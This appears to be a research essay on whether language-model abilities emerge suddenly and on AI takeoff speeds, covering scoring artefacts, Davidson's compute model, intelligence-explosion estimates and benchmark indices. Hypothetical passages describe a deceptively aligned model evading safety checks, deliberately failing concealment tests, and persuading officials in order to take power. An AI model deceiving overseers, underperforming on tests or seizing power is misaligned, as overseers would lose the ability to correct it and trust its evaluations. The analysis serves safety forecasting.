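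Schaeffer and colleagues also produced jumps where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress photographs and rebuild them, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. Then they defined a score that counted only images with an error below a cutoff. For some cutoffs, the ability to rebuild images seemed to appear suddenly.

This shows that a score can create a jump, but not that scores created all the reported jumps. The paper says that language models may still have emergent abilities, but Schaeffer was less careful when he told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

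### Seven steps to a zodiac sign

The same multiplication applies to steps of reasoning as to tokens. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (Son, Ko and Choi, 2025) presents a test of everyday reasoning in Korean. Some questions ask for a date in the lunar calendar and take five steps. Others ask for a person's zodiac animal and take up to seven, because the model has to work out the person's age from clues such as who speaks politely to whom. A model that gets each step right half the time would solve fewer than 1% of the seven-step questions, while one that gets each step right 90% of the time would solve 48%.

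Son and colleagues tested 20 models. Those trained with fewer than about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations scored close to zero. Above that level scores rose sharply, with OpenAI's o1 reaching 45%. The researchers then looked at each step separately, fitting a straight line to the results of all but the top five models and using it to predict how those five would do. This worked for every step except the last.

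The last step of a zodiac question is a simple division, which is unlikely to be an ability that only the largest models have. Son and colleagues therefore suggest that errors from the earlier steps accumulate and show up in the final answer. This is plausible, but they did not prove it. If errors accumulate, a straight line should fit a little worse at each step, but the fit failed only at the last step, which matches that pattern only loosely. Each half of the test also has just 50 questions, so a single question moves a score by two points. The models came from different companies and had different training data, so size was not the only thing that varied.

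### Does partial credit measure the ability?

Berti and colleagues object to edit distance as a measure of arithmetic because it measures how much an answer looks like the right one, not whether the model can add. For example, the correct answer to 4237 + 5487 is 9724. A model that answers 2724 has only one wrong digit, so its edit distance is one, but its answer is off by 7,000.

Berti and colleagues also criticise the larger test's graphs for plotting accuracy on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 10% to 100% looks no bigger than a rise from 1% to 10%. They think the rise from 10% to 100% should still be called a jump.

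The first objection is right about what edit distance means, but it doesn't show that GPT-3's arithmetic arrived without warning. Edit distance showed that something relevant was improving in small models. Even if it is a poor way to grade arithmetic, it would have been more useful than a row of zeros for forecasting the 175-billion-parameter model.

Wei and colleagues had considered the scoring explanation in 2022 and found it incomplete, because some abilities also jumped on scores that give partial credit. One such score is BLEU, which compares a model's text with a reference text by counting the runs of words they share. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that BLEU can also exaggerate small changes. It multiplies together the match rates for runs of one, two, three and four words, so if any of these rates is zero, the whole score is zero. In their simulations, a small rise in the error rate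 per token produced a steep fall in BLEU.

Another of Wei and colleagues' tests raises a more serious problem for the smooth scores. They took six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA's accuracy had jumped and measured the loss on the correct answers. That loss had been falling even among models whose accuracy was no better than chance, which seems to support Schaeffer and colleagues. But three of the tasks were multiple choice, and on those the loss on the wrong answers was falling too. Wei and colleagues explain that larger models give fewer extreme probabilities, which improves the average loss for both right and wrong options. The two losses separated only at a certain scale, where accuracy also rose. The smooth improvement among the smaller models therefore reflected little improvement in telling right answers from wrong ones.

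### Du's threshold in training loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, looked for jumps along a different axis, training loss, which measures how well a model predicts its training text. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, using between 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens for each. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens, tested the copies on 12 sets of questions, and plotted the results against training loss.

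Models with equal losses did equally well, whether they were small models with long training runs or large models with short ones. On eight of the question sets, performance improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of school maths problems. On these, all three models did no better than guessing until their loss had fallen to about 2.2, and then they began to improve.

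Du and colleagues then rescored the two exams with continuous measures. The first was the probability that the model gave to the correct option, which began to rise at the same threshold. The second was the Brier score, on which lower is better, and it was already improving before the threshold. With four options, a model with no ability to answer the questions can still score 0.75² + 3 × 0.25², or 0.75, by giving each option a probability of 25%. A model that puts 90% on a wrong option and splits the rest evenly scores about 1.75. The early models' scores were falling towards 0.75 but not past it, so the models were becoming less confident in their wrong answers without getting better at the exam.

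This is good evidence that scoring alone does not explain the MMLU results. Performance climbs gradually once the loss falls below 2.2, so in the terms used for past technologies, the graph shows a slope change with no level jump. Du and colleagues did not rescore the maths problems, where the answer is a chain of steps and exact match is most likely to distort the results. The 2.2 figure also does not apply to other developers' models, because loss depends on the training text and on how a developer divides it into tokens.

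Other studies have found similar bends and jumps on continuous scores. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Gu and others, who mixed made-up biographies into ordinary web text. Whether a model learned the biographies changed abruptly with its size and with the share of biographies in the mixture, and both changes appeared in the loss. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) examines how models learn grammar during training. For most grammatical rules, accuracy rises over the same stretch of training as a continuous measure of how strongly the model prefers the correct sentence. The overall training loss falls smoothly throughout and doesn't indicate when the model will learn any particular rule.

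### Identical models with different luck

Most graphs of emergence show one model at each size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) examines what would happen if developers trained the same model hundreds of times and changed only the random seed, the number that sets a model's starting values and the order of its training examples.

In one experiment, researchers trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, training 200 models at each size with different random seeds. At many sizes, most models either had learned a method that worked on longer numbers or had not, with few in between. As the models got larger, the share that succeeded rose gradually, and so did the average accuracy of the successful ones. But the most common result jumped from low to high at a particular size. A researcher who trained only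 one model per size could therefore get a smooth curve with one seed and a sudden jump with another.

Suppose the chance that a model gains an ability in training is 20% for a small model, 50% for a medium one and 80% for a large one (these numbers are invented). If a developer trains one of each, the ability will first appear in the small model 20% of the time, in the medium one 40% and in the large one 32%, and it won't appear at all in the remaining 8%. The underlying chance rises evenly with size, but if the ability appears, the developer sees a jump and can't know beforehand at which size it will come.

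Exact match could have created the two groups, so Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with a continuous score, the loss on the worst token in each answer, and still found two groups. That score, like exact match, depends on the weakest token, but a second experiment used ordinary loss. Zhao and colleagues took a small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, reset its final layers to random values and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU questions, the models again split into two groups (p < 0.001). Their losses on general text formed a single group, so those losses could not be used to tell which models had succeeded.

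Most of the gap between the two groups on MMLU came from the answer format. The models in the lower group had not learned to reply in the multiple-choice format, so they scored close to 0%, worse than guessing. Zhao and colleagues worked with small or partly retrained models, since nobody can afford to train a frontier model 80 times. It is unknown whether the largest models vary as much from seed to seed.

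Their results do not fully support either side. Each model either had the ability or lacked it, even on a continuous score, which counts against the idea that jumps are only a matter of scoring. But there was often no single size at which the ability appeared. Addition did have a sharp minimum, since almost no model succeeded until it had three layers or a certain width, but models had to be well above that minimum before most of them succeeded.

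Sun and Wang, whose work Berti and colleagues also describe, analysed public results for 1,186 models on six benchmarks and for 4,569 models on six harder ones. They found no sharp transition on any of the twelve. Zhao and colleagues' experiment suggests why this is weaker evidence against sudden jumps than the large sample implies. An average over thousands of models can rise smoothly even if every model jumped, provided that they jumped at different sizes.

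### A jump can depend on the score and still be real

The arithmetic experiment established that a jump on exact match is not enough to show a sudden change inside a model. Du, Zhao and others established that some abilities do begin to improve at a distinct point, even on scores without a built-in threshold. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, likewise attributes some reported jumps to the choice of score and others to changes that continuous measures also detect. Researchers do not yet know which changes in behaviour reflect changes in the model's internal workings. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, cited by Berti and colleagues, argue that performance curves cannot answer this question and that researchers have to find the mechanism inside the network.

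The jump can depend on the score and still be real, and the model's internal workings may not matter to people who rely on its results. A company that wants software to do its accounts has no use for sums with one wrong digit. For that company, the change from 8% to 80% accuracy turned a useless tool into one that might be worth checking, even though edit distance improved smoothly.

The right score therefore depends on the purpose. To judge what a model can do in practice, overseers should use a score that matches how the task succeeds or fails, which for many tasks is all or nothing. Even then, p^T, the chance of getting all T steps right with accuracy p on each, can be too low an estimate of success. A model that checks its work can recover from a wrong step, and one that may try repeatedly needs to succeed only once. For forecasting the next model's abilities, a continuous score is usually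 better because it can show improvement while the all-or-nothing score is still zero.

Researchers have made some progress with such forecasts. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes several methods. One, PassUntil, samples answers until the model gets one right, which makes even tiny success rates measurable. Another gives small models extra training on the task itself, so that the ability appears earlier, which helps predict when it will appear without the extra training. A third uses continuous scores, which made results on five common benchmarks more than 80% predictable from experiments with 0.01% of the target compute.

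*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proposes a way to tell the two kinds of jump apart. A researcher fits a curve to the models' confidence in the correct answer before the jump, uses it to predict the scale at which accuracy will rise sharply, and compares the prediction with what happens. If confidence also jumps, the scoring did not cause the jump in accuracy. Du and colleagues' results suggest also checking whether the continuous score has passed the level a model could reach by guessing.

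With deceptive alignment, overseers would need both kinds of score, and the continuous one could badly mislead them. Suppose a model with hidden aims must get through 100 safety checks without giving itself away, and passes each one independently (the numbers are again invented). If it passes each check 95% of the time, it gets through all 100 less than 1% of the time. At 99% per check, it gets through all of them 37% of the time, and at 99.9%, 90% of the time. Successful deception would seem to arrive suddenly, and the increase would be real, even though the pass rate per check had risen by less than five percentage points.

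The number of slips per 100 checks would fall more evenly, from 5 to 1 to 0.1. In principle, this decline could provide the early warning that all-or-nothing scores don't. But if overseers saw five slips in one model and one in the next, they might conclude that the newer model was more honest when it had only become better at hiding. They could reduce this ambiguity by measuring skill at concealment separately, for instance by telling each model to conceal something and counting how often it gets caught. A model with hidden aims might fail this test on purpose, so the results would be most reliable for models too weak to see a reason to do so.

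## Smooth in compute, fast in years: Davidson's 2023 takeoff model

If overseers catch a weak model trying to deceive them, they have time to respond only until developers build one that can deceive them well. Nobody has measured that interval, but *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimates a related one, the length of takeoff. In his model, AI improves smoothly as effective compute grows, yet takeoff could last only a few years, or even less than one.

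### Distance divided by speed

Davidson measures takeoff as the time between when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and when it could readily automate all of them. Each task counts in proportion to what people earned doing it in 2020, and "readily" means that organisations could profitably fit AI into their work within a year. The 20% threshold is fairly arbitrary, but a few isolated successes, such as automated driving, might be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the world. At the starting point, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to a world economy of about $100 trillion. Davidson thinks that by the end point AI could very probably disempower humanity for good if it aimed to.

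The distance is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI for 100% of tasks than for 20%. Davidson's best guess is 10,000 times as much, or four tenfold steps, though he finds anything from about one step to eight plausible. The speed is the yearly growth of effective compute in the largest training run. If that growth is steady, then:

years of takeoff = log₁₀(size of the gap) ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth)

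At fivefold growth a year, closing a 10,000-fold gap takes 4 ÷ 0.7 = 5.7 years. Davidson expected faster growth than this during takeoff and thought it could reach 100-fold a year.

| Gap in effective compute | 5-fold growth a year | 10-fold growth a year | 100-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 17 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 10,000-fold | 5.7 years | 4 years | 2 years |
| 100 million-fold | 11.4 years | 8 years | 4 years |

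Every cell in a row describes the same curve against the logarithm of effective compute, and the cells differ only in how many years the curve takes. The size of the gap matters more than the growth rate. Going from fivefold to 100-fold annual growth shortens takeoff by a factor of less than three, because even 100-fold growth covers only two tenfold steps a year. Davidson's range for the gap changes the length of takeoff by a factor of eight.

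### A small gap or a large one

Davidson draws his evidence about the gap from biology and machine learning, and he treats all of it as weak. In people, a 10% bigger brain goes with about five extra IQ points. He extrapolates "heroically", in his word, to a brain ten times bigger, which would add about 120 points. That seems enough to get from a fifth of tasks to all of them. The equivalent for an AI model would be 10 to 100 times more training compute.

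The difficulty of splitting up jobs also suggests a small gap. The tasks within a job depend on one another, and companies typically take decades to reorganise work around partial automation. They won't have time if takeoff lasts only a few years, so AI might have to be almost good enough to do a whole job before it could readily take over any of it.

On the other side, AI has different strengths from people. It might automate many tasks through speed, memory or vast practice while remaining far from able to do the rest. Extrapolations from the GPT series suggested that some language tests would take about 10,000 times more compute to solve than others, and tasks in the economy vary much more than those tests. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that crossing the gap might take two more improvements of that size, or about five steps. The gap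 would also exceed five steps if AI could learn a fifth of tasks from exercises lasting seconds but needed month-long exercises for the rest.

The brain comparison is the weaker evidence because it treats intelligence as a single scale, and AI's progress has been uneven. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected frontier AI agents' papers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, mention an automated pipeline that produced a paper accepted by peer reviewers, though at a workshop, and they call this an early proof of concept. The unevenness suggests a larger gap, but nobody knows how to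 convert it into tenfold steps.

If full automation needs only 1,000 times as much effective compute as today's largest training run, and today's AI can't yet automate 20% of tasks, the gap must be smaller than three tenfold steps. So the easier it is to build AI that can do everything, the faster takeoff is likely to be.

### How AI's help raises the speed

Davidson splits effective compute into three factors:

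effective compute = quality of software × computation per dollar × dollars spent

He first estimated how fast these would grow if AI did none of the work. The largest run would grow about fivefold a year at first, partly because developers would use a rising share of the world's AI chips for it. Once that share could rise no further, growth would slow to about 2.5-fold a year. The average is about half a tenfold step a year, so a four-step gap would take eight years. A two-step gap would take only two or three years, because developers could cover half of it by using a larger share of the chips.

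AI's help makes this faster. Suppose AI takes over a share *s* of research tasks. The human researchers can then focus on the rest, which multiplies the work done on each by 1 ÷ (1 − *s*). If AI at least keeps up on its tasks, automating half of research doubles the output. The gain may be larger because many more AIs than people could work on the automated tasks, but the tasks that still need people limit it. Under Davidson's best guess for the strength of this bottleneck, the gain is at most the cube of 1 ÷ (1 − *s*), which is eightfold when AI does half the tasks.

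An invented example shows how even the minimum gain shortens the timeline. The gap is four tenfold steps, each of which would take two years without AI's help. AI does 20% of research tasks at the start and automates another 20% over each step.

| Research tasks automated | Time for the step without AI's help | Time with AI's help |
|---|---|---|
| 20% rising to 40% | 24 months | 17 months |
| 40% rising to 60% | 24 months | 12 months |
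| 60% rising to 80% | 24 months | 7 months |
| 80% rising to 100% | 24 months | 2 months |
| Whole gap | 8 years | 3.2 years |

Automation never jumps in this example. Each tenfold increase in effective compute automates the same share of tasks, so plotting automation against compute on a log scale gives a straight line. But someone who extrapolated from the time it took to go from 20% to 40% would expect the rest to take more than four years, when it takes less than two.

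The example oversimplifies by assuming that AI's help with research speeds up spending as much as software, and by ignoring that ideas get harder to find. Still, its overall effect is about right for Davidson's model, because in his simulations automation also shortened takeoff by a factor of about 2.5. In his best-guess scenario, takeoff lasted about 12 years without AI's help, when he modelled human investment in more detail, and about five years when AI helped.

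### A forecast from 2023

Davidson was unsure of nearly every number in the model, so he ran it many times with values drawn at random from ranges he thought plausible. The median takeoff was 2.9 years, and the middle 80% of runs ranged from 0.8 to 12.5 years. He then adjusted the results by eye, allowing for some kinds of sudden progress and some delays that the model leaves out.

| Davidson's probability in 2023 | Takeoff across the whole economy | Takeoff in AI software and hardware research |
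|---|---|---|
| 10% | Under 4 months | Under 1 year |
| 20% | Under 10 months | Under 2 years |
| 50% | Under 3 years | Under 5 years |
| 80% | Under 10 years | Under 12 years |
| 90% | Under 20 years | Under 25 years |

Takeoff across the economy is the shorter of the two because Davidson expected AI to automate AI research first. By the time AI could do 20% of the economy's tasks, it would already be doing more than 20% of AI research, so progress would be faster.

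Very little of this depends on a jump. Even if progress had no sudden kinks, Davidson gave about a 15% chance to a takeoff of less than a year. He gave only about a 6% chance to a jump around the human level equal to more than ten years of progress, the threshold AI Impacts used for past technologies.

He described his probabilities as "massively in flux", and some of his inputs soon looked too slow. He assumed that the efficiency of training software doubled every two and a half years, although most measurements in particular areas gave a doubling time of one to two years. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) settled on about six months for language models. If effective compute keeps growing about tenfold a year, a four-step gap will take four years to cross without any help from AI, instead of Davidson's original eight. But some of the recent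 growth comes from rising spending, which may not last.

The model also quantifies Arnold's point that a smoother takeoff tends to start sooner. If the difficulty of full automation stays the same, shortening takeoff by two years delays its end by about three years, because weaker systems do less to speed up the research.

The length of takeoff matters to overseers partly because of what they can learn during it. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson argues that safety research is probably most useful on systems that resemble the dangerous ones but aren't dangerous yet, and a fast takeoff leaves less time to study them. But his framework can't predict when AI will become superhuman at deception. The time between the first clumsy deception and a competent one could be most of the gap or a small part of it. In the invented example, two tenfold steps take 29 months at the beginning and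 less than ten months at the end.

### When the feedback sustains itself

In the 2023 model, spending and the number of chips keep growing while AI helps with research. Daniel Eth and Davidson, writing for Forethought, asked instead whether progress could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips once AI fully automates AI research. Better software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would then improve the software further. But each improvement is harder to find than the last.

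Economists summarise the balance in a number called r, the returns to research effort. If r is above 1, the growing workforce more than makes up for the harder problems, and each doubling of software efficiency takes less time than the one before. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, write this as:

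next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Here p is smaller when researchers working in parallel get in one another's way or when computing power for experiments limits them. Suppose p is 1 and the first doubling takes six months. If r is 0.5, the next two doublings take 12 and 24 months. If r is 2, they take 4.2 and 3 months, and all the doublings, including the first, take a total of about 20 months. Software would then become infinitely good, following the same kind of curve that implied ships of unlimited size by 1869.

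Software can't improve without limit, so Davidson and Houlden's model includes a ceiling between 6 and 16 tenfold improvements above the first AI that can fully automate AI research. As software approaches the ceiling, r falls. They estimated r at between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and assumed that full automation would at first make software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast as in recent years. They concluded that there was about a 60% chance of more than three years' worth of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years' worth.

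Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, report estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 from historical data on three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation.

Several things could slow this progress. Researchers test ideas by running experiments on chips, and nobody knows whether useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If they must, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion. Large training runs can also take three months or more, while the last tenfold step in the invented example took only about two. To keep up that pace, developers would have to train more efficiently or keep improving a model they had already trained.

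Tadepalli objects that the usual model treats research labour as a single quantity, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, which supplies more labour for tasks AI can already do, from capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do. Doubling efficiency would give a company twice as many AI researchers, but they still couldn't do the tasks that AI hasn't learned. On this view, rapid acceleration depends more on AI learning those tasks than estimates of r alone suggest.

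Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, examine whether AI's help is already enough to sustain an acceleration, before full automation. They add up two effects of a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency on the rate at which researchers find further improvements:

total effect = direct effect + effect through better AI

The direct effect is how much existing ideas make new ones easier or harder to find. The other term multiplies the effect of efficiency on AI's capabilities by the effect of those capabilities on research. Without more people or compute, progress accelerates only if the two terms add up to more than 1%. If the direct effect were 0.4% (an invented figure), better AI would have to contribute more than 0.6%.

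Cunningham and colleagues estimated what a self-sustaining acceleration would require, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's single score for a model's general ability. They calculated that each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Since the launch of coding agents, a point has added roughly 9%. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and think the effect has been growing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

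In Davidson's 2023 model, AI's help shortens takeoff even if the feedback falls short of the threshold and progress would fade without rising investment. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's progress had already roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI's help. Benjamin Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that making researchers 1.6 times as productive makes overall AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast, because progress also depends on compute and other inputs.

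If a software explosion raised effective compute a thousandfold on the same chips, and developers used the same amount of raw compute for each training run, the new models would form a vertical line on a graph of capabilities against raw compute. They could still be exactly on trend against effective compute. Forethought warns that rules based on the amount of computing power would therefore quickly go out of date for the leading developers, even though its argument doesn't need a discontinuous jump in capabilities.

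### World output as the metric

Davidson times takeoff by what AI could do, whereas Christiano uses what happens to the economy. Under Christiano's test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Output should likewise double over eight years before it doubles in two. Christiano chose output because he thought it was a good indicator of other large effects, including military advantage.

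The *Takeoff speeds report* measures how quickly doubling times shrink. It divides each doubling time by the next and calls a ratio of 4 or more fast and 2 or less slow. In its example, output doubles in 24 years, then 8, then 2, then 1, which gives ratios of 3, 4 and 2. Davidson labels the drop from 8 years to 2 "fast" because its ratio is 4. But the sequence passes Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, because the eight-year doubling comes before the two-year one, and output more than doubles in the four years before the one-year doubling begins.

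Davidson calculated ratios between 2 and 2.7 for the four doublings of world output between 1100 and 1913, and below 2 for every doubling since. The Industrial Revolution would therefore have counted as slow under the threshold of 4. AI Impacts found that a ratio above 4 was plausible only around the beginning of agriculture. Christiano's best guess in 2017 was a ratio of about 2 for the transition to advanced AI, while Davidson expected a couple of ratios of 3 or 4.

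AI capabilities can also improve much faster than economic output grows. Davidson distinguishes capabilities takeoff, the improvement in what AI can do, from impact takeoff, the growth in its effects on the world. Laws, caution and a lack of machinery could spread the impact over decades. In his model, unlimited AI labour with no extra physical capital would increase world output only four- to sixfold, because work such as building houses also needs physical equipment. The same labour could make hardware research about 100 times as productive. Davidson expected that, if humans keep control of AI, capabilities takeoff would take about three years, but AI would take about ten to spread from 20% to more than 95% of economic tasks.

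AI could also become capable of disempowering humanity before it has much economic impact. Regulation might keep it out of the economy until a misaligned system takes power by force, in which case the impact would arrive all at once. Davidson gave about a 15% chance that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy, about 3% of output, when it first gained that capability.

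Daniel Kokotajlo builds a broader objection on this possibility in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*. He is concerned with the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Better AI would bring about both that point and faster economic growth, but the two might require different AI abilities and take different amounts of time to follow. Speeding up the world economy could require designing products, building factories and competing with established companies. Winning a political struggle might take one very capable system that costs a million dollars a day to run, far too expensive to replace ordinary workers.

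A misaligned system might need to do even less than that. Kokotajlo suggests it could win simply by persuading officials that its safety training had worked and that people who wanted more safeguards were paranoid. Many respected people would presumably be saying so already. The time between a deceptively aligned model's creation and the point of no return could therefore be much shorter than the years new technology takes to affect world output.

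Kokotajlo also gives the precedent of European empires, which by 1700 ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, while world output was still roughly on the trend it had followed since antiquity. Output began to grow much faster only in the nineteenth century. He admits that the comparison is loose, and we can't infer from European conquest how quickly an AI system could take power. But the precedent does show that a lasting shift in power can happen before output growth speeds up.

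Measuring takeoff by output can also mislead in the other direction. In one of his scenarios, a government takes over the country's computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI soon neutralises its opponents, but it costs too much to transform the economy, so output doubles in four years before it doubles in one, which counts as a slow takeoff under Christiano's test.

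Given these scenarios, anyone who uses output as a warning has to explain why that warning should coincide with the point of no return. The scenarios don't show that the point of no return will come first, and Kokotajlo doesn't say they do. He proposes instead calling a takeoff slow if, before that point, there are small failures to learn from, widespread concern about the risk, many different AI systems and projects, and visible upheaval in the world. This definition is closer to what overseers need, but it is hard to quantify.

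### Revenue and the pace of organisations

AI companies' revenue responds sooner than world output and is easier to measure than the share of tasks AI could do. Todd calls it his favourite benchmark because customers pay only if they expect something useful, which makes it the hardest to game. The leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of eightfold a year in the first months of 2026.

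Much of this apparent acceleration comes from adding two companies together. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it. The same effect appears in an invented example where one company always grows 3.5-fold a year and a smaller one always grows tenfold.

| Year | Larger company at the start | Smaller company at the start | Total | Growth of the total |
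|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 11 | – |
| 1 | 35 | 10 | 45 | 4.1-fold |
| 2 | 123 | 100 | 223 | 4.9-fold |
| 3 | 429 | 1,000 | 1,429 | 6.4-fold |

The combined growth rate rises every year even though neither company's does. Todd therefore wanted to see what happened once Anthropic had most of the revenue. If Anthropic kept growing tenfold a year, the whole industry would have accelerated. If it had mainly been taking customers from OpenAI, its growth would slow towards OpenAI's. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew at an annual rate of 81-fold, but Todd doubted that this could last because there weren't enough chips to serve that many customers.

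Revenue can also grow fast while the economy looks normal. If revenue starts at 0.1% of world output (an assumed share) and grows 4.7-fold a year, it reaches 1% after a year and a half and 10% a year and a half after that. Someone watching output would see little for the first year and a half. Revenue also leaves out models that a company uses only for its own research, because they earn nothing directly, and a dangerous model could first appear among them.

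Kapoor and colleagues argue that the pace of social change will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on how quickly AI's capabilities improve. Narayanan and Kapoor set out a related view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet. In the 2026 essay, Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take AI-driven AI research seriously. But if AI discovers new drugs faster, for example, patients will still wait years for clinical trials unless someone changes how trials work.

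This is a good reason to expect world output to lag behind capability, and it fits Davidson's distinction. It is less reassuring about the risk inside an AI company, because software research needs no clinical trials and, as Chan and colleagues point out, a developer can put an improved system to work on its own research almost immediately. Overseers are slow to change too. A government that takes years to change how it approves medicines may take as long to create a way to stop a dangerous AI project, and capabilities takeoff could be over by then.

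## The 2024 speed-up on four measures

In Davidson's model, AI progress gets faster in calendar time as AI takes over research. Progress did speed up around 2024, but probably because companies changed how they trained their models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a speed-up on three of the four metrics it examined, starting around when the first reasoning models came out. These models write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Companies train them largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded when it succeeds.

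### One scale from 38 benchmarks

A single benchmark can't track progress for long. Weak models all score near 0%, strong ones all score near 100%, and models now improve so fast that they may spend only months in between. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by putting many benchmarks on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They assume that a model's score depends on its ability C, the benchmark's difficulty D, and a slope α that differs between benchmarks:

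expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is a logistic function, which makes an S-shaped curve. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, two units above 88%, and three units above 95%. A developer whose models start at 50% and gain one unit a year would see their scores rise by 23 points, then 15, then 7. Progress on that benchmark seems to be slowing, although ability is rising at a constant rate.

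The formula also allows comparisons between models that never took the same test. Suppose one model scores 88% on an easy test and 27% on a hard one (invented numbers, with slopes of 1). Its ability is two units above the easy test's difficulty and one unit below the hard test's, so the hard test is three units harder. If an old model scored 50% on the easy test and a new one scored 73% on the hard test, the new model's ability is four units higher.

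Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The units are arbitrary, because doubling every ability and difficulty and halving every slope would fit the scores equally well. The published index therefore sets its scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026).

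The fit doesn't use release dates or compute, so nothing forces the results onto a straight line over time. But the spacing of the scale depends on the formula, so any speed-up on the ECI is measured in units set by that formula. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that benchmarks may only be able to rank models, and that a ranking can't show whether progress is accelerating. The ECI gets its distances by assuming that, on any given benchmark, each extra unit of ability multiplies the ratio of right answers to wrong ones by the same factor. Another formula could keep the models in the same order but stretch the top of the scale, which would bend a straight line upwards.

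A single number also doesn't show which tasks a model is unusually good or bad at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding benchmark than its overall ability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a test that uses images.

### Human hours and the logarithmic axis

METR's time horizon has units that are easier to picture. As Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the method, METR gave 228 software tasks to professional engineers and timed them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, although for 29% of the tasks METR had to use an expert's figure instead. AI models then try the same tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve for each model:

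ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and a and b are estimated from the results. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half. GPT-4's is about 4 minutes, so it has about a 50% chance of completing a software task that takes an engineer 4 minutes. The time horizon does not depend on how long the AI takes.

A horizon that doubles every four months grows from 1 hour to 8 hours in one year and to 64 hours in two. On an ordinary axis, the last four months account for half the graph's height, and the first year is barely visible. On a logarithmic axis the growth is a straight line, which can obscure the fact that the latest doubling added 32 hours while the first added one.

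METR's method treats each doubling of task length as an equal increase in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by estimating from the data how difficulty for AI rises with human time. Difficulty was almost flat for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This means some of the growth in horizons after GPT-4 took relatively little improvement in the models. It can't explain the later speed-up, because horizons kept growing at least as fast after passing half an hour.

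The ECI and the time horizon largely agree. Ho and colleagues found that their ability score accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. On their scale, the best models gained 0.55 units a year, which corresponds to horizons growing 7.6-fold a year, or doubling about every four months.

### Eight curves, judged by their predictions

Epoch AI used four metrics: the ECI, the 50% time horizon, an index it built from several maths benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code. It fitted eight curves to each.

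| Curve | Score at time t | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | A constant pace |
| Two straight lines | One line for reasoning models and one for the rest | A possible jump and a new pace |
| Line with an optional bend | a + bt, with at most one change of slope | At most one change of pace |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | A pace that rises by less each year |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | A pace that rises by the same amount each year |
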